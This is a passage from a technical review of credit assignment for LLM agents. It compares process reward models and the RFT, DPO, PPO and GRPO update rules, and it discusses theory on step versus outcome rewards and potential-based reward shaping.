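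DM-PRM, from *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 1 December 2026), uses a different kind of judge, a decision model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. Fan and colleagues send it the task, a log of the whole attempt, and one question for each step: given everything earlier in the log, did this step make progress towards completing the task? The model returns a probability $p$ for each step. It gets no training for this purpose, so there are no target scores and no loss.

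The raw probabilities need a point of comparison before they can act as credit. Fan and colleagues standardise them over all the steps of the attempts at the same task:

$$c = \frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, not the squashing function above. The floor of 0.1 keeps small differences from becoming large credits when all the steps have similar scores. Training then adds a weighted $c$ to the advantage that the reinforcement learning method computes from outcomes.

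This worked on ALFWorld but not on WebShop. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong thing, so its purchases scored low and its searches scored high. Training on these credits therefore made the agent browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues solved the problem by comparing each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases. The credits of each kind then sum to zero, and the outcome reward determines how often the agent buys. The average score of each kind of action reveals the mismatch before training starts, but someone has to check for it and define the kinds.

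The method has a clear advantage when an agent is still bad at a task. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. In those groups, averages, any-success labels and best-child values computed from the attempts would be zero for every step. The decision model still gave high scores to finding and opening the fridge, and scores near zero to actions that did nothing.

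The last line of the log given to the decision model shows whether the attempt succeeded, so the model's scores might only reflect the outcome. On ALFWorld they mostly did not, since the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and actions that had no effect scored the same in successful and failed attempts.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which covers two simulators and one agent model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method also needs more human input than "one question per step" suggests. For ALFWorld, the question's wording specifies that a useful new move counts as progress, but not a repeated move or one involving an object the task does not need. The decision model, Jev 1.13, is closed. Fan and colleagues do not know what data it was trained on, and a training run that loses access to it waits and then stops.

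### The cost of labelling

Of the studies here, only Xi and colleagues' measured the resources used by two labelling methods, branching and temporal-difference learning, side by side. The other figures are in different units. Lin and colleagues, for example, report that the whole QLASS procedure took one or two days on WebShop, and four or five on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, using four or eight A6000 graphics cards.

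Some of these costs recur because a score that describes the present policy goes out of date as the agent improves. AgentPRM (Cornell) therefore collects new attempts and retrains its PRM in each of three rounds, and iStar updates its PRM continually. The progress advantage and DM-PRM use fixed models, so their only recurring cost is scoring new steps. For DM-PRM, this was about 12 cents per round of 128 attempts and under 20 dollars for a full training run.

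| Method | Data behind the scores | Other requirements | What a score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM (Cornell) | 10,000 attempts per round; 70,000 in some tests | success check, repeated tasks | success of the present policy |
| Branching, as in Xi and colleagues | 1 attempt per task, 16 continuations per step | success check, a way back to earlier steps | whether any of 16 tries succeeds |
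| QLASS | one pruned tree per training task | success check, a way back to earlier steps | best result found from here |
| AgentPRM (Fudan) | 16 attempts per task | success check | success of the present policy |
| InversePRM | 10,000 expert attempts and 10,000 by the agent | a capable expert | value under a reward that favours the expert's steps |
| SWEET-RL | 15,000 recorded programming attempts; 6,000 for design | reference solutions | share in the better attempt's lead |
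| iStar | the agent's own training attempts | a ranking of attempts, a second model in training | share in the better attempt's lead |
| Progress advantage | none | a trained model, its reference and their token probabilities | advantage under the model's earlier training rewards |
| DM-PRM | the agent's own training attempts | access to an outside model, a question for each environment | judged progress towards the goal |

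## How rejection sampling, online DPO and PPO update the agent

RFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO all take steps that the agent has written and make each one more or less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, fits them into one formula. Applied to the steps of an attempt, and without its averaging over length, the direction of an update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

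where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change them to make action $a_t$ more probable. The weight $w_t$ sets the size of the change, and a negative weight makes the action less probable. The algorithms differ in which steps they train on and what weight each step gets.

An agent's training loss covers only the text it generates. Song and colleagues mask the instruction and the observations from the loss, because the model doesn't need to learn to generate observations such as web pages.

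### Copying the successes

RFT gives every step of a successful attempt a weight of 1 and every step of a failed attempt a weight of 0. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to grade-school problems as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the existing solutions.
2. Sample 100 new solutions to every training question.
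3. Discard those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation.
4. Where several of the rest use the same equations in the same order, keep one.
5. Add the survivors to the existing solutions and fine-tune the pre-trained model again from its original state.

For an agent, the environment's final reward replaces the check on the answer. Song and colleagues, who use RFT as a baseline, add the agent's successful attempts to the expert ones. The loss is the usual one for imitation, restricted to successes:

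$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ succeeds}]\,\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the attempts. Failed attempts drop out of the sum, but they still affect the result, because actions that often lead to failure become rarer in what remains. The loss is lowest when the model takes each action as often as it occurs among the successes. In a pass-or-fail task, Q and V are probabilities of success, so Bayes' rule gives that share:

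$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi(a\mid s)\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Adv}(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

RFT therefore makes an action more probable exactly when its advantage is positive. It assigns credit to individual steps without ever scoring one.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove the same formula for any strictly positive reward when each attempt is weighted by its return. They also prove that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every situation. Using the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards raises the expected reward by the variance of Q across the actions, divided by V. The gain is zero if all actions are equally good or the agent always takes the same one.

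In the mug example, the agent starts by taking the mug (A) half the time. RFT raises this to $0.5\times0.6/0.4 = 0.75$, since three of the four successes began that way. It also raises the probability of washing the mug from 0.8 to $0.8\times0.75/0.6 = 1$. If nothing else changes, the agent's success rate goes from 40% to about 61%. But RFT still trains the agent to copy the lucky cabinet search (B), which is one of the four successes. A second round on fresh attempts should raise A to 0.92, making the mistake rarer, but each round requires new attempts.

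The formula assumes unlimited attempts and a policy that can store a separate probability for every situation. With only ten attempts, one more failed search would have cut B's share of the data to zero, and one more lucky search would have raised it to two-fifths. A neural network also has to compromise between situations, and Štrupl and colleagues point out that its errors then count most in high-value situations that the agent visits often. RFT therefore supplies few examples from the situations where the agent most often fails, and none from a task that it never completes.

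Removing duplicates also changes the shares. If the three successful attempts that took the mug used identical steps, Yuan and colleagues' fourth step would keep only one of them, and A's share would fall back to 0.5. The effect is large in practice. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, of which about five were distinct. Removing the duplicates still gave better results for three of the four models they compared. Variety seems to matter more than accurate frequencies, at least in mathematics.

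Learning from attempts that succeeded by luck is a problem in real data as well. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained models on correct solutions that the models had generated themselves, some of which contained wrong or irrelevant steps. Adding more of these solutions for a fixed set of problems could stop helping or make the model worse. Agents may have the same problem, because their successful attempts also contain steps that did not help, but this evidence comes from math.

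RFT is attractive because very little can go wrong during the update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that giving failures negative weights leaves the objective with no upper bound. Training can keep improving the objective by lowering the log-probability of a failed attempt, even while the model's performance collapses. RFT leaves out the failures, so its objective is bounded and training is stable.

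A PRM can replace the success filter. In Choudhury's formulation, rejection sampling could perform the policy update by taking a situation from a recorded attempt, sampling several responses to it, and training on the one the PRM scores highest. With an accurate PRM and two samples at the start of the mug task, the chosen action is A unless both samples are B, so A makes up 75% of the training data. With four samples, it makes up 94%. The success of the lucky search then affects the agent only through the PRM.

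A developer can also weight responses instead of keeping some and dropping others. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards from an AI judge to weight responses in supervised fine-tuning of chat models. It reports better results than online DPO with AI preferences. A PRM could supply the rewards for an agent in the same way, though the paper's experiments did not test this.

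### Preferring one attempt to another

Multi-turn DPO uses the failures that RFT throws away. In Song and colleagues' version, the agent first learns to imitate expert attempts, then makes one attempt of its own at every training task. The attempt with the higher final reward, the agent's or the expert's, becomes the preferred one, $\tau^+$, and the other becomes the rejected one, $\tau^-$. If both earn the same reward, the pair is of no use and they discard it. The agent then trains on the pairs with the loss

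$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+\mid u)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-\mid u)}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the agent from the start of the round. Song and colleagues ran two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld.

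The loss comes from the objective behind the progress advantage, which rewards high returns and charges for moving away from the reference. For whole attempts, the policy that best satisfies it obeys

$$r(u,\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid u)} + \beta\log Z(u)$$

$Z(u)$ depends only on the task, so it cancels when one attempt's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss, with no reward model left in it. (With random environments the equation is only approximate, because the policy cannot choose how the environment responds.)

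Online DPO gives every step of the preferred attempt a positive weight and every step of the rejected one an equal negative weight. The size of these weights starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to favour the preferred attempt over the rejected one. Where both attempts contain the same action in the same situation, the two weights cancel.

Pairing each success in the mug example with each failure gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. In 12 of them, a success that began by taking the mug is preferred to a failure that began with a search. In 2, the lucky success that began with a search is preferred to a failure that began by taking the mug. The other 10 pairs share their first action, so they don't affect it. Of these 10, 3 compare washing the mug with skipping the wash, and another 3 differ only in what happened after the washing.

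The first step therefore gets six votes for A to every vote for B, whereas RFT's data has three examples of A to every example of B. At the start of training, the net push on an action is its share of the successes minus its share of the failures:

$$\frac{\pi Q}{V}-\frac{\pi(1-Q)}{1-V} = \frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{Adv}}{V(1-V)}$$

For A, this is 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. On average, whole-attempt DPO, like RFT, pushes each action in the direction of its advantage, but individual pairs can be badly wrong. One of the two pairs that favour B does so because of an attempt in which the agent correctly took and washed the mug but then failed.

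Under Song and colleagues' own pairing rule, if the expert takes the mug and washes it, the agent's six failures would instead yield six pairs and its four successes would yield ties. Four of those pairs would favour A over B and none would favour B, so the lucky search would do no harm. But the agent would learn nothing from a success of its own that used a better method than the expert's. On a task with graded rewards, such as WebShop, however, the agent can win a pair by scoring higher than the expert.

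Setlur and colleagues tried to apply the negative weights to the mistake itself. On their mathematics problems, standard DPO largely stopped improving as they added more problems. In their per-step version, the rejected solution ends at the "first pit", the step after which the model's continuations lead to wrong answers on average. This improved performance as much as using eight times the training data, compared with twice the data for RFT. However, finding the first pit requires sampling several continuations from each step, the same branching that can produce labels for a PRM.

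### Ranking two fresh steps

Both previous methods can run on stored attempts, which become less representative of the agent's behavior as it changes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, moved the sampling inside the training loop. At every update, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model chooses the better one, and the DPO loss raises its probability relative to the other's. Although the current model has just written the pair, they treat it as fixed data when they compute the update, which keeps the calculation as simple as in ordinary DPO.

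Guo and colleagues tested summaries and chat responses, which end after one reply. Choudhury's version for agents works on one step at a time:

1. The developer trains the PRM on the agent's attempts and collects the situations that they passed through.
2. For each situation $s$, the current agent writes two responses, each with its own reasoning and action.
3. The PRM scores both. The higher-scoring response becomes $a^+$ and the other $a^-$.
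4. The agent trains on the pair, and then the whole process repeats with new attempts.

The loss has the same form as before, with steps in place of attempts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

The PRM scores an action before the agent carries it out, so steps 2 to 4 need no contact with the environment until the next round. Each pair has the same format as two replies to a chat prompt, so Choudhury could use existing training tools. Failed attempts lower the PRM's targets for the actions that led to them. They also give the agent situations to practise on, so it can learn a better way out of one it reached by mistake.

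At the start of the mug task, half of the pairs contain one A and one B. A PRM that scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.2 ranks A higher in all of these. In the other half, both responses contain the same action, and their true values are nearly equal. The PRM still ranks them unless the developer discards pairs with similar scores, so the agent may learn an arbitrary preference between two ways of phrasing the same thought. Same-action pairs become more common as training goes on. When the agent takes the mug 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs compare A with B.

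Online DPO uses only the order of the scores, so it is insensitive to a PRM that scores everything too high. But it also gives a trivial difference, such as 0.41 against 0.40, the same weight as a large one, such as 0.6 against 0.2.

The more important trade-off is between the noise in outcome rewards and the consistent error a PRM can introduce. Outcome rewards score B higher in some attempts but A, the better choice, higher in more of them, so the noise averages out over enough attempts. If the PRM has learned the wrong order, it ranks B above A in every pair that contains both, and sampling more pairs does not correct the error.

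### Weighting each step by its advantage

PPO is a policy-gradient method, and these methods set $w_t$ to an estimate of the advantage. The simplest estimate uses only outcome rewards. It is the attempt's reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of all the attempts at the task, and it is the same for every step. In the mug example the baseline is 0.4, so each step of a successful attempt gets +0.6 and each step of a failed attempt gets −0.4.

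Action B gets +0.6 once and −0.4 four times, an average of −0.2. Action A gets +0.6 three times and −0.4 twice, an average of +0.2. Both averages equal the true advantages, but averages over only five samples are very noisy. If the agent made five new searches, each with a 20% chance of success, two or more would succeed about 26% of the time. With the baseline still at 0.4, B's average weight would then be zero or positive.

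Attempts are expensive, so a developer wants more than one update from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that reusing a batch in a plain policy-gradient method often leads to destructively large changes. PPO's remedy starts from the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, and maximises

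$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and clip forces the ratio into the stated range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops rewarding an increase in A's probability once it has gone from 0.5 to 0.6. It stops rewarding a decrease in skipping the washing once that has gone from 0.2 to 0.16. If an earlier update moved a probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full correction in place. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, which is a firm bound on how far one update can move the policy.

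For language models, PPO usually computes the ratio for each token, so clipping limits a whole step much less tightly than $\epsilon = 0.2$ suggests. A ten-token step could become $1.2^{10}$, or about six, times as probable before every token reached its limit.

In each round of PPO, the current policy makes a batch of attempts, a value model helps estimate the advantage at each point, and the policy trains on the batch for several passes. The value model also trains, by reducing the squared error of its predictions. The updated policy then becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the next batch.

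### PPO's value model and a separate PRM

The value model predicts $V(s)$, which improves on a single baseline for the whole task because it adjusts to what has already happened. Once the agent holds the mug, its chance of success is 0.6, and measuring the rest of the attempt against 0.4 gives it too much credit. With the group average as baseline, washing gets an average weight of +0.35. With a baseline of 0.6 it gets +0.15, its true advantage. (The excess does not bias the update, because it applies equally to every action available there, but it adds noise.)

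Generalised advantage estimation can also use the predictions to divide credit among the steps of an attempt. For example, in the attempt that took the mug, washed it and failed at the third step, using the outcome alone gives every step a weight of −0.4. With accurate predictions and $\lambda = 0$, each step's weight is the change in predicted value, so the three weights are +0.2, +0.15 and −0.75. They still add up to −0.4, but only the third step has a negative weight.

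PPO can therefore assign credit step by step without a PRM, provided that its value model is accurate. According to *DeepSeekMath*, accurate values may be hard to learn for every token because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. A developer who distrusts the value model can set $\lambda$ close to 1, but this brings back most of the effect of luck on the weights. At $\lambda = 0.95$, even with perfect values, the three weights become −0.33, −0.56 and −0.75, so both good steps count as mistakes.

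A PRM that predicts $Q(s,a)$ takes both the situation and the proposed action as input, so it can compare two actions before the agent takes either. PPO's value model takes only the situation, so it can evaluate an action only from the situation that follows, which the agent does not know until it has acted. This is why a PRM can rank pairs for online DPO or pick actions at run time, while PPO's value model by itself cannot.

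Errors in the value model and the PRM also have different effects. Subtracting a number that depends only on the situation leaves the average update unchanged, so at $\lambda = 1$ a poor value model adds noise but does not change what the agent learns to do. At lower values of $\lambda$, it also introduces bias. When a PRM is used as the reward, the agent is trained to maximize its scores, including the mistaken ones. The value model has the advantage of training continually on the agent's latest attempts, whereas Choudhury's PRM stays fixed until the next round.

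A system can contain both a PRM and a value model. In Choudhury's formulation, PPO can treat each recorded situation as a separate one-reply problem, with the PRM's score as the reward. The value model learns the average PRM score in each situation. At the start of the mug task, with an accurate PRM, every A gets about +0.2 and every B about −0.2. Outcome rewards give the same averages, but individual results vary by chance. Unlike online DPO, PPO also uses the size of the difference between A and B.

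In the other arrangement, PPO receives a whole attempt with a PRM score after every step. The developer then has to know what the scores mean, because PPO adds up rewards over time and a Q-value already includes the rewards expected later. If the Q-values for taking and washing the mug were used as rewards, they would total 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35, and one more harmless step with a Q-value of 0.75 would raise the total to 2.1. The agent would get more reward for taking unnecessary steps. Rewarding the change in Q-value from one step to the next avoids this, because the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the first and last.

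### GRPO's group average

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but removes the value model. The agent makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and every token of attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the mug example, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each step of a successful attempt gets +1.22 and each step of a failed one gets −0.82. These values are the simple outcome-based estimate on a different scale, and the lucky search gets the same credit as any other success. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference from the mean is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update except any penalty for drifting.

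*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a PRM. This version standardises the step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and all later ones. The paper reports better results on mathematics problems with step scores than with outcomes alone. The sum makes sense for a PRM that grades each step separately, but with a PRM that predicts Q, it would count the same expected success repeatedly.

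### The penalty for drifting

A PRM's scores become less reliable as the agent starts to take actions that were not in the recorded attempts. Choudhury therefore penalises the new policy for moving away from the one whose attempts trained the PRM. The objective has the same form as the one behind the progress advantage, with the PRM's score $Q_\phi$ in place of $Q^*$ and the previous round's policy as the reference. The optimal policy is again the old one with each probability multiplied by $e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta}$ and rescaled. For the mug task, it takes A with probability 0.60 at $\beta = 1$, 0.69 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the PRM had the two scores the wrong way round, these would be the probabilities of searching the cabinet, so a larger $\beta$ reduces the harm from a bad PRM but also the benefit from a good one.

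PPO for language models usually applies the KL penalty by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at every token. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead, to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. In DPO, the penalty enters through the reference model, but it restrains the policy less than one might expect because the loss for a pair always falls as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. If the PRM prefers A every time, no probability of A below 1 minimises the loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. Much of the restraint on the policy comes from the learning rate, the length of training and the shrinking number of mixed pairs.

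The choice of reference model also affects how far the agent can drift. Guo and colleagues keep the original SFT model as the reference throughout, which limits the total drift. Choudhury updates the reference each round, so the agent can move far from its starting point as long as a new PRM is trained as it changes.

Some developers drop the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out when training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools. A rule checks the answers, so there is no learned reward model to become unreliable. This reasoning does not apply to an agent trained on a PRM's scores, because the PRM is itself a learned reward model.

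### Memory, sampling and tuning

RFT needs the least memory because only the agent has to be loaded during the update. DPO adds a frozen reference model. With stored pairs, a developer can compute the reference probabilities once and then unload the reference model, but online DPO keeps producing new pairs and also needs a judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes DPO's simplicity and low compute to having no reward model and no online optimisation. Online DPO with a PRM uses both, but it still doesn't need a value model.

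PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, according to both *DeepSeekMath* and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training it takes far more memory than running a frozen model of the same size. GRPO saves that memory but needs several attempts at every task to compute its average reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. For an agent, each attempt would be a full run through the environment. PPO can in principle learn from one attempt per task.

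The methods differ in when and how much they run the environment. Song and colleagues needed one attempt per training task in each round, or 3,321 on ALFWorld. Choudhury needed 10,000 attempts per round to train the PRM, and the policy update then sampled only single steps. When PPO and GRPO train on whole attempts, they have to run the environment for every new batch. This is fast in a text game, but it can take up most of the training time when each action has to wait for a real website. RFT can also draw new samples from the current model. In *DeepSeekMath*, this online version did about as well as ordinary RFT at first and clearly better later on.

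PPO has the most settings to adjust, and some of them strongly affect performance. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping scored 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ but 0.70 with $\epsilon = 0.3$, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39. The policies were tiny networks, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models. Song and colleagues chose DPO over online reinforcement learning because they considered the latter unstable and inefficient, but they had to adjust DPO too, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 on WebShop and ScienceWorld and 0.5 on ALFWorld.

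| Method | What one update trains on | Effect of a failed attempt | Models loaded besides the agent | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | stored successes | none directly | none | samples per task, filter |
| Multi-turn DPO | stored pairs of attempts | all its steps become less probable, except those shared with the success | frozen reference | $\beta$, pairing rule, rounds |
| Online DPO with a PRM | two fresh responses to a recorded situation | lowers PRM targets, supplies situations | frozen reference, PRM | $\beta$, choice of situations, rounds |
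| PPO | a batch of fresh attempts, for several passes | depends on each step's estimated advantage | value model in training; reference and reward model if used | $\epsilon$, $\lambda$, $\beta$, passes per batch, value-model training |
| GRPO on outcomes | a group of fresh attempts per task | all its steps become less probable, unless the whole group fails | reference and reward model if used | group size, $\epsilon$, $\beta$ |

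## What theory says about step rewards and outcome rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared learning from two versions of the same recorded attempts, one listing the true reward of every step and the other only the total reward. They proved that learning from totals requires no more attempts than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that is polynomial in the length of the task.

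### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method turns the second version into the first. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, by minimising

$$\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)-R\Big)^2$$

over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward models. $H$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the total for attempt $\tau$. The learner then writes the fitted rewards into the data and runs any algorithm that needs step rewards.

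Fitted rewards that are accurate for the policy that made the recordings may still be wrong for a new policy. The risk depends on coverage, which is how well the recordings represent what the new policy would do. There are two ways to measure it:

$$C_{\text{attempt}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{old}}(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{step}}=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)}$$

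Here $d^{\pi}$ is the probability of an attempt, or of a step, under the new policy, and $d^{\text{old}}$ is that probability under the old policy. For example, an agent walks through a corridor of 50 rooms, each with two doors into the next. The old policy picks doors at random, and the new one always goes left. Each left door is twice as likely under the new policy, so $C_{\text{step}}=2$. The whole sequence of left doors is $2^{50}$ times as likely, so $C_{\text{attempt}}$ is about $10^{15}$.

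Totals describe whole attempts, so one would expect the second number to matter. Jia and colleagues show that the first is enough. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded attempts.

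The proof has to rule out large errors that cancel. For example, a fitted model could score the first 25 rooms too high and the last 25 too low, and still get every total right. Many recorded attempts pass through room 25, and what happens afterwards does not depend on how they got there, so the data combine different routes into the room with different routes out. If the model's error differed much between routes in, some of the totals would be wrong. The error must therefore be almost the same for every route in, and likewise for every route out. This holds at every well-visited situation, so a new policy that joins pieces of old attempts cannot build up a large error. Situations where it fails are rare in the recordings, and the new policy reaches them at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often as the recorded attempts do.

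### What the theorem leaves open for agents

A polynomial gap between outcome rewards and step rewards can still be large. For one algorithm, Jia and colleagues' guarantee with outcome rewards requires $H^3$ times as many attempts as the existing guarantee with step rewards, where $H$ is the number of steps. That is 125 times as many for a five-step task and 125,000 times as many for a 50-step task. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so the true gap may be much smaller, and the paper doesn't determine its size. The theorem rules out a factor like $2^{50}$, but a developer with a 50-step task could still need far fewer attempts with step rewards.

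In the corridor, the situation was just the current room, whereas an LLM agent's situation is its whole history. Different histories never merge, so $C_{\text{step}}$ becomes as large as $C_{\text{attempt}}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for DPO on tokens, where the last situation contains the entire text. The guarantees for step rewards and outcome rewards get worse in the same way, so the comparison between them still holds, but neither guarantee is useful. Real agents do better than these guarantees because a neural network treats similar histories alike, which the coverage numbers don't account for.

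On pass-or-fail tasks such as ALFWorld, the true step rewards are zero until the end, so the theorem's two versions of the data are identical. A PRM instead supplies Q-values, which are estimates that a developer usually computes from outcomes. A PRM trained on these estimates can make the information in its training attempts easier to use, but it adds no information about the task unless it has another source, such as SWEET-RL's reference solutions or DM-PRM's outside model.

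### Adding up advantages and adding up Q-values

The second theorem concerns rewards that a PRM can supply. Take any policy $\mu$, good or bad, and reward the agent at every step with the advantage under $\mu$. Averaged over attempts by the agent's policy $\pi$, the rewards add up to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected final reward. $J(\mu)$ does not depend on the agent, so the policy that collects the most advantage is also the one that does best at the task.

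Jia and colleagues prove with a two-step example that Q-values do not have this property. In a shopping version, the agent first picks shop B or shop C, then chooses carefully or carelessly. The policy $\mu$ always goes to B and chooses carelessly, which earns 0. Its Q-values for the first step are 0 for B and 1/2 for C.

| Attempt | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
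| B, carefully | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, carelessly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, carefully | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, carelessly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to C and earns 2/3 instead of 1. The advantages reproduce the true rewards exactly, because $J(\mu)=0$.

Jia and colleagues conclude that using a Q-function in place of the reward is theoretically incorrect. Their conclusion applies to summing Q-values over an attempt. It does not apply to ranking actions within one situation, as online DPO does in AgentPRM (Cornell), because Q-values and advantages rank those actions in the same order. In the example, an agent that always picks the action with the higher Q-value first learns to go to C and choose carefully. If it has also practised in B, its new Q-values are 1 for B and 2/3 for C, so a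 second round finds the best policy.

The guarantee for advantages is also sensitive to errors. If the learned advantages have a root-mean-square error of $e$ on the training data, the resulting policy can fall short of the best by up to $2H\sqrt{C}\,e$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures how well the data cover every possible policy. With $C=4$ and $e=0.01$, this bound is 0.2 for a five-step task. For 50 steps it is 2, which is uninformative because two success rates can differ by at most 1.

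### Rewards that cancel along the attempt

The result about advantages is closely related to a much older one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to help a learner. They start from any function $\Phi$ of the situation, called a potential, and add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

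to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma=1$ and a potential of zero at the end, everything cancels along the attempt except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential at the start. The agent cannot change that number, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

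In the mug example, let the potential be the agent's chance of success, set to 0 when the episode ends. That chance is 0.4 at the start, so the added rewards sum to 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 whatever steps the agent takes. A success then earns 0.6 in total and a failure earns −0.4. If the developer didn't set the final potential to 0, an agent that washed the mug and stopped would earn 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 for a failed task.

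When actions have deterministic results and $\Phi=V^{\mu}$, the shaped reward for a step is exactly its advantage under $\mu$. The theorem about advantages is then a case of shaping that also allows for errors. Shaping itself tolerates errors better, because its guarantee holds even if the potential is incorrect or changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history, provided the discount in $F$ matches the one in the return. A developer can therefore use a PRM's score of the history so far as $\Phi$. A bad PRM would slow training but would not change which policy is best.

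Developers often give up part of the shaping theorem's guarantee. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using agent with a potential difference, but applies it to whole attempts and then standardises it within a GRPO group. The paper therefore treats the theorem as a reason to expect sound behaviour, not as a proof of it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts.

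*Tev* (2026) deliberately drops the guarantee so that failed attempts at long tasks still earn some reward for partial progress. Any passing attempt still scores higher than any failing one, but a policy that passes less often can have a higher average score. For example, a policy that always stops at 90% progress would average 0.9, while one that passes half the time and otherwise makes no progress would average 0.5.

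Shaping rewards that cancel out can still speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several standard algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. The learner gets a head start, which matters less as it gains experience. The proof covers learners that store Q-values, not language models trained with PPO.

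### Progress under a different policy

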